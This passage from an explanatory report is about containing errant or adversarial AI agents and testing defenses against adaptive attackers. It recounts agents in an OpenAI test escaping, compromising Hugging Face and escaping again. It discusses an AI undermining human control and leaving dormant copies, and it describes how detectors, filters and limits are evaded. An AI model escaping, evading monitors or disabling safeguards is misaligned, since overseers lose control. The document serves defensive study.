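Airlock's advantage was clearer across the full set of tests, which included 1,832 runs on networked computers, 161 in a physical smart home and 24,266 simulations. In the main tests on the networked computers and in the smart home, it blocked every faulty action after the alert. It also preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that let no faulty action through. When an error had spread widely, the optimized cut preserved 46 points more healthy work than full quarantine.

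The smart-home runs also show why this kind of containment has to be automatic. Without containment, the first preventable faulty lamp command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alert. The person who acknowledged OpenAI's alert in September took three minutes, which is fast for a human but would have been much too slow in the smart-home runs.

Even automatic orders can arrive late. By default, Airlock allows 400 milliseconds for an order to take effect, plus a 50-millisecond margin, so it does not rely on a switch to prevent an action due in less than 450 milliseconds. At the busiest site, about one order in 100 took 2.3 seconds or longer. The optimized cut therefore first blocks more than it needs to, waits for each site to confirm, and then releases whatever it did not have to stop.

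All this depends on a complete record of what the agents exchange. Zhan and colleagues cite the July attack as an example of the problem, but they designed Airlock for faults and for agents that do not adapt to evade it. If the supervising programs had not handled traffic to the package server where the July agents exchanged messages, Airlock could not have identified which agents had read those messages. Airlock also relies on another detector for many of its alerts, so it can stop an error from spreading further but cannot guarantee that anyone notices the error in time.

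### Who may order a stop

Different people have different ways to stop an AI agent's actions. A user can end a session, and a developer can halt a model on its own computers. The victim of an attack can cut off access to its own network but usually cannot stop the attacking agent.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets it request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. This can help with a model that has proved dangerous over weeks or months, but it is far too slow for an attack that spreads in minutes. A company also cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

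Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, acknowledges that developers in the United States largely set their own rules for such risks. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. A developer that spends 20 percent extra on monitoring or halts its training for a week loses ground to rivals that do neither, and a common rule would reduce that disadvantage. OpenAI already bears these burdens, so it would gain if its competitors had to bear them too.

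Lehane also wants developers to promptly notify an organization if their models bypass its security and gain significant access to its protected systems or data. In July, such a notice would have come too late to stop the attack, because Hugging Face had cut off the agents a week before OpenAI learned they were responsible. It could still help a victim work out which passwords to replace.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers much larger emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidental causes, such as a runaway interaction between many agents, and adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control.

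| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation and defensive AI |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and dividing up national networks | Shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power |
| Highest | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power |

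Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers suit accidents, because the dangerous process ends once the connection between its parts is broken. An adversarial AI adapts to each measure, so people should authorize a planned series of increasingly severe steps. But in the first minutes people may not yet know which kind of incident they face, and the July attack had features of both. A sensible compromise is to let software make narrow, reversible stops in either case, and to require human approval for anything that would disrupt people unconnected to the incident.

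That approval matters because broad stops can do enormous harm. Disconnecting an entire data center, one of the stops Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji describe, could also cut off hospital records, payments and other services unrelated to the dangerous model. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe and losing power could affect life-support equipment. An official who expects such harm may wait too long to order a shutdown, or never order one.

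One narrower option is to block a single job. If a developer can do this within 35 seconds, officials are less likely to need to disconnect the building where the job runs. This works only while the dangerous system is still on computers its developer controls.

Gruetzemacher's main answer is to make society better able to withstand a shutdown, for example with secure food and medicine supplies and backup power. Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if the threat were real. Ordering it is worthwhile on average if the chance of a real threat is above 5 percent. If preparation cut the cost to $500 million, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent, and officials could justify acting earlier, on weaker evidence.

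Gruetzemacher also suggests that credible preparations would deter an AI from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of succeeding. This is speculative, since it assumes the AI would weigh its chances and could be deterred by them. The case for backup power and secure food supplies is stronger, because they would be useful in a large blackout or network failure whatever the cause.

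Gruetzemacher argues that officials must remove the threat before they end a shutdown and restore service, or the incident may start again. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI in July, when agents got out again within about a day of tests resuming on a rebuilt server. A hostile AI could make the threat harder to remove by leaving dormant copies on other devices. Officials would then have to keep essential services closed while they searched for copies, without a reliable way to know they had found them all.

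## Testing the defense against an attacker who adapts

Airlock's tests and most trading halts involved mistakes or panic rather than adaptive attackers. Researchers have studied adaptive attackers since at least the 1990s. Such an attacker can evade the detector, corrupt what it learns, trigger it in ways that harm its owner, feed false signals to programs that rely on them, or finish before any response takes effect. Each method has a countermeasure, but a countermeasure to one can make another easier.

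### Slipping past the detector

The simplest way to avoid setting off a tripwire is to stay below its threshold. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated stock market with surveillance rules for detecting the fake orders used in spoofing. In one setup, a fixed spoofing script set off an alert in every session. A search program then tried 80 variations and penalized any that caused alerts. The variation it chose kept about 81 percent of the script's gain without causing any alerts. Across 24 setups, the chosen strategies caused no alerts in 2,400 new sessions.

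A detector trained on examples flagged all 2,400 sessions. Those sessions used the same family of strategies as its training examples, so the result does not show that it would catch a different kind of strategy. The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions from a legitimate large trader.

The evasion was also fragile. Strategies developed without order limits set off alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods when Nandi and colleagues replayed them on real price movements. After the program repeated its search using real prices, its strategies set off alerts in only three or four. Realistic practice therefore helps an attacker a great deal, which is a reason to keep the exact settings of a live defense private.

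An attacker can also exploit differences between how the detector and the target handle the same data. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied detectors that read copies of network messages and predict what the receiving machine will do with them. The prediction can be wrong because some machines accept damaged messages that others discard. An attacker can add messages that the detector reads but the target discards, which can make the attack look harmless to the detector. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular detectors on the market, and all four were vulnerable to every type of attack they tried.

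The best defense against an attacker who adapts is to check each action where it takes effect. Vigilante's detectors ran the vulnerable program itself, which avoided the need to predict how it would treat a message. A gate that must approve each action avoids this too, and it can be built to block every action if it crashes. If an attacker crashes a detector that only reads copies of the traffic, actions continue unchecked.

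A gate has to measure the right quantity. One gate in the simulated market rejected a single order for 60 units but accepted six orders for 10 units each at the same price. Capping the total across orders fixed this.

### Corrupting what the detector learns

Some defenses generate filters automatically from captured attacks, which gives the attacker a chance to corrupt the filters with misleading examples. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) demonstrated this on Polygraph, a system that learned to recognize computer worms.

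One version of Polygraph blocked only messages that contained every feature shared by all the captured samples. A worm's author could add irrelevant features to the early copies, so that the filter would require them too. Later copies could then get past the filter by leaving one out. Each time the system corrected the filter, the next copies could leave out another.

Newsome and colleagues modeled a worm that could infect a million machines. Polygraph stopped a version without irrelevant features after 4,990 infections, or about 0.5 percent of the machines, but a version with 400 such features infected 330,000. The researchers favored the defense by assuming that every new filter reached all machines instantly.

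Suggested defenses include learning methods designed to cope with misleading samples, training on samples from a source the attacker does not control, and analyzing what each feature does. Analyzing the features is the strongest defense when an attack exploits a particular flaw, because the attacker cannot leave out the part that exploits it. Vigilante built its filters this way.

An AI agent that misuses its normal permissions may have no such telltale part. If a detector keeps updating its baseline for normal behavior, the agent could increase its data transfers a little each week until large ones looked normal. One defense is to also compare the agent's behavior with a baseline that only a person can change.

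### Turning the defense against its owner

Ptacek and Newsham warned that attackers could trick automatic countermeasures into acting against legitimate users. Chung and Mok demonstrated this with systems that write their own filters in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). In an allergy attack, the attacker induces the system to block harmless traffic.

Newsome and colleagues found a related weakness in a version of Polygraph that scored messages by how suspicious their features were. If the worm copied features from a certain kind of legitimate message, Polygraph had to either block those messages or miss every copy of the worm.

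An attacker can abuse account lockouts without misleading any learning system. If a website locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that customer out on purpose.

The best countermeasure is a response that targets the source of the trouble and is easy to reverse. The website could slow guesses from unfamiliar devices while still letting the customer sign in from their usual phone. A system that writes filters could test each one on recorded legitimate traffic before using it. The recordings have to be recent, or the test will miss harm to a service people started using last week.

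### Feeding false signals to traders

Some defenses and trading programs react to signals that other people can easily fake. From 2009 to 2014, the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao placed thousands of orders that he did not intend to trade, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The orders were for E-mini futures, the contracts at the center of the 2010 flash crash. The orders made supply or demand look larger than it was, and when other traders reacted and the price moved, Sarao often made real trades at the artificial price. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and admitted illicit gains of at least $12.8 million.

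Much of the spoofing was automated. The futures regulator, the CFTC (2015), alleged that Sarao had adapted a trading program in about June 2009 to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program moved the orders as the price changed, which kept them visible but unlikely to trade. It allegedly ran on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015. The authorities did not stop it until April 2015, nearly six years after the alleged adaptation, when British police arrested Sarao at the request of the United States.

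One of those days was the day of the flash crash. The CFTC alleged that the program had put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market in the two hours before the crash. In a proposed settlement, Sarao admitted manipulating the price that day (CFTC, 2016). But a study co-written by a former SEC commissioner found it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash (Fortune, 2016). Both can be true, since Sarao could have moved the price without causing the crash.

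Traders can protect themselves by relying on signals that are expensive to fake. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated 1,160 market days with 10 fast traders who used displayed orders to predict prices and 1,000 agents who valued shares in other ways. Spoofing harmed the fast traders but indirectly helped the other agents, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

Ignoring displayed orders often discards real information. In data from one day in 2012, Nandi and colleagues found that the balance of displayed buy and sell orders strongly predicted the next price moves of Intel and Microsoft shares. A compromise is to use both displayed orders and completed trades but give more weight to the trades, which cost a manipulator money to fake.

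### Finishing before the response

The Slammer worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine before anyone began blocking it. Newsome and colleagues noted that even a finished filter is difficult to send to every machine before a worm infects them all.

Deception can make the delay much longer. Suppose the defense needs 10 seconds to create and distribute each new filter, and the worm has 400 irrelevant features to drop one at a time. The worm can then spread freely for at least 4,000 seconds, or more than an hour.

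When a single action does all the harm, such as deleting the only backup, detecting it immediately afterward is too late. The best defense is to check or delay such an action before it takes effect.

Checks of this kind also restrict honest work. Nandi and colleagues gave AI agents legitimate trading tasks and found that the only rule they broke was the one against trading with themselves. The gates blocked every such trade, but the stricter gate also reduced the trading volume of an agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 15 percent. Of that agent's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on how many prices it could quote at once, and only nine exceeded the cap on total size. A designer can use such a breakdown to decide which rule to reconsider first.

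### A trigger that is too sensitive or not sensitive enough

An attacker can deliberately set off a sensitive trigger, or avoid setting off an insensitive one by staying below its threshold. Suppose a website has 10,000 customers and locks an account for a day after a certain number of wrong passwords. The table shows what an attacker who knows every username could do each day.

| Wrong passwords that lock an account | Guesses possible without locking any account | Guesses needed to lock everyone out |
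|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | About 10 million | 10 million |

A strict limit on password guesses gives the attacker few tries at each account but makes it easy to lock out every customer. A loose limit makes mass lockouts harder but allows more guesses, and no setting in between removes both problems.

The website can ease the dilemma by changing the response as well as the limit. After five wrong passwords, it could ask for a code from the customer's phone instead of locking the account. This would stop an attacker who doesn't have the phone and delay the customer by only a few seconds. A severe response, such as closing the account, should require evidence that an outsider cannot easily fake.

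### Why hidden limits help and what they cost

A designer can also make the limit unpredictable. The mathematics comes from inspection games, which model how to deter someone from breaking a rule when an inspector cannot check everything. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on public transport in Munich as an example. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, checking one passenger in 20 makes the average cost of dodging equal to the fare. In general,

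share of passengers to check = fare ÷ fine

The checks have to be random. If inspectors always checked the same trains, dodgers would take the others.

A similar calculation works for a limit on copying data. Suppose an intruder with a stolen password makes one request for customer records. The software refuses any request over the limit and locks the account. Employees sometimes need 80 records for their work.

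| Limit | Intruder's best request | Average number of records stolen | Legitimate 80-record requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Always 60 | 60 | 60 | All |
| 60 or 100 at random, kept secret | 60 | 60 | Half |
| 60 or 100 at random, but the intruder finds out which | Whatever the limit allows | 80 | Half |

With the secret limit, a request for 60 records always succeeds, while a request for 100 succeeds half the time and yields 50 on average. The intruder therefore does better by asking for 60. The secret limit protects the records just as well as a permanent limit of 60 would, but blocks only half as many legitimate requests.

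The strict limit does not even have to apply half the time. The smallest share that removes the intruder's reason to ask for more is

share = (large request − small request) ÷ (large request + cost of being caught)

If an intruder who is caught loses only the refused records, this is 40 ÷ 100, or 40 percent. If the intruder also loses the stolen password, and that is as bad as losing another 100 records, it falls to 40 ÷ 200, or 20 percent. Similarly, a higher fine for fare dodging allows fewer ticket checks.

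The main drawback is that employees cannot know in advance whether a large job will go through. The limit also has to stay secret. An attacker with many accounts could sacrifice one to discover a shared limit, so the software should choose each account's limit separately. Avenhaus reports that habitual fare dodgers in Munich often recognized the inspectors before a check, which may help explain why fines covered only about half the cost of inspections.

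A defender can reveal the odds of a check without revealing when each check will happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers an inspector who has only a few checks to use over a longer period, against an opponent who can count them. Suppose an auditor can check one of two nights, and an attacker would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. Under von Stengel's formula, the auditor should check the first night with probability one third and otherwise save the check for the second.

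If an inspector with a limited number of checks commits in advance to a random schedule, the opponent obeys the rules as long as any checks remain. Once the checks run out, nothing deters a violation. A company with a daily budget for reviewing alerts should therefore keep attackers from learning when that budget has run out.

False alarms make deterrence harder because they also burden the inspector, who then has a reason to check less, and this makes some violations worthwhile. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector can restore deterrence by publicly committing to accept a certain rate of false alarms. A company that relaxes its limits whenever employees complain cannot credibly make that commitment.

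### What a fair test needs

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that defeated 12 defenses for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

Researchers have known for years that a fair test needs an attacker who knows the design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense has been fully specified. If the designers later change the defense, they need to test it against a new attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an attacker unaware of the defense as only a sanity check. It adds that if knowing the design barely helps the attacker, the attack was probably too weak. Google DeepMind similarly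 tested defenses against adaptive attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), because a real attacker who knows the defense is likely to tune the attack to it.

The test should also place realistic limits on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computing power it takes to break. But a rate limit or lockout works by restricting attempts, so a test that ignored those restrictions wouldn't show whether the defense works. Testers can let the attacker practice freely on a private copy, then enforce the real limits in the final attack. Real attackers may be able to practice this way too, since anyone can buy many of the security products in use.

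An AI model that refuses to attack a defense does not test it. Nandi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to design trading strategies that would evade their rules, and it declined in all 240 rounds. But their simple search program found strategies that worked.

Testers should report false trips and prevented harm along with detections, because a count of alerts can mislead. In the simulated market, one gate blocked orders that would bring a trader's total above twice the normal quantity at the best price. One alert went off only when the total was at least three times the normal quantity. Orders that passed the gate could never set off that alert, so a count of zero didn't measure how well the detector worked.

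If the real defense can adapt, it should also adapt during the test. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) studied attacks on image-recognition systems and found that defenses reached their full strength only when they also adapted, and that adaptive attacks then had very limited success. The paper studied only one type of system, but it shows that adapting does not always favor the attacker.

### Equal speed against an abler attacker

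When both sides are equally fast, the attacker gets no extra tries before the defender responds. But a more capable attacker can make each try more likely to succeed and less likely to be noticed. In the attempts model, raising the success rate per try from 1 to 5 percent and lowering the chance of being caught from 5 to 2.5 percent would raise the attacker's overall chance of success from about 17 to 68 percent at the same speed.

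An attacker can also prepare for months and then strike on a holiday weekend, when few people are available to answer alerts. A fast response does not remove the advantage of that preparation.

The defender, however, decides which actions are possible, which need approval and which take a day. Suppose the more capable attacker has to pass three independent barriers and has a 68 percent chance of passing each. The chance of passing all three is about 31 percent. If the final step is a bank transfer that is held for a day, and reviewers cancel nine out of ten fraudulent transfers, the chance of success falls to about 3 percent.

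A more capable attacker might get through all three barriers at once or fool the reviewers more often. But greater capability does not by itself shorten the one-day wait. To avoid the wait, the attacker has to take control of the system that enforces it or find another way to get the money.

Nandi and colleagues provide some evidence that restrictions can reduce the advantage of greater ability. They compared their original search program with stronger ones in a simulation whose price responses were based on Microsoft and Intel shares. The table reports gains in the simulation's own units, and the cap it refers to limited displayed orders to twice the normal quantity at the best price.

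| Stock | Cap | Gain from the original search | Highest gain from any search | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No | 2.84 | 5.03 | 77% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 2.68 | 2.84 | 6% |
| Intel | No | 2.00 | 3.32 | 66% |
| Intel | Yes | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2% |

Better search helped the attacker much more without the cap than with it. The cap had hardly reduced the original program's gains, so testing against only that weak attacker would have made the cap look almost useless.

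The comparison has limits. Repeated runs of the same search differed by a factor of up to 1.6, and the cap helped less when only orders near the current price could affect it. Even the stronger programs could adjust only six settings of one kind of strategy. A more capable attacker might do something the designers had not considered, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they exploited previously unknown flaws.

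A defender can also lose control of its own systems, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did that month. An attacker with administrator access may be able to cancel a delay, delete a backup or silence an alarm. The systems that enforce delays and store backups therefore need separate credentials that the agents they constrain cannot access.

Matching the attacker's speed is not enough when a single success does permanent harm, as when an intruder copies confidential records. The defender then has to keep fewer records within reach or limit how quickly anyone can retrieve them. When the defender can cancel or undo an action, a slower and less capable defense may still succeed if someone notices the action in time and the attacker cannot disable the means of reversing it.
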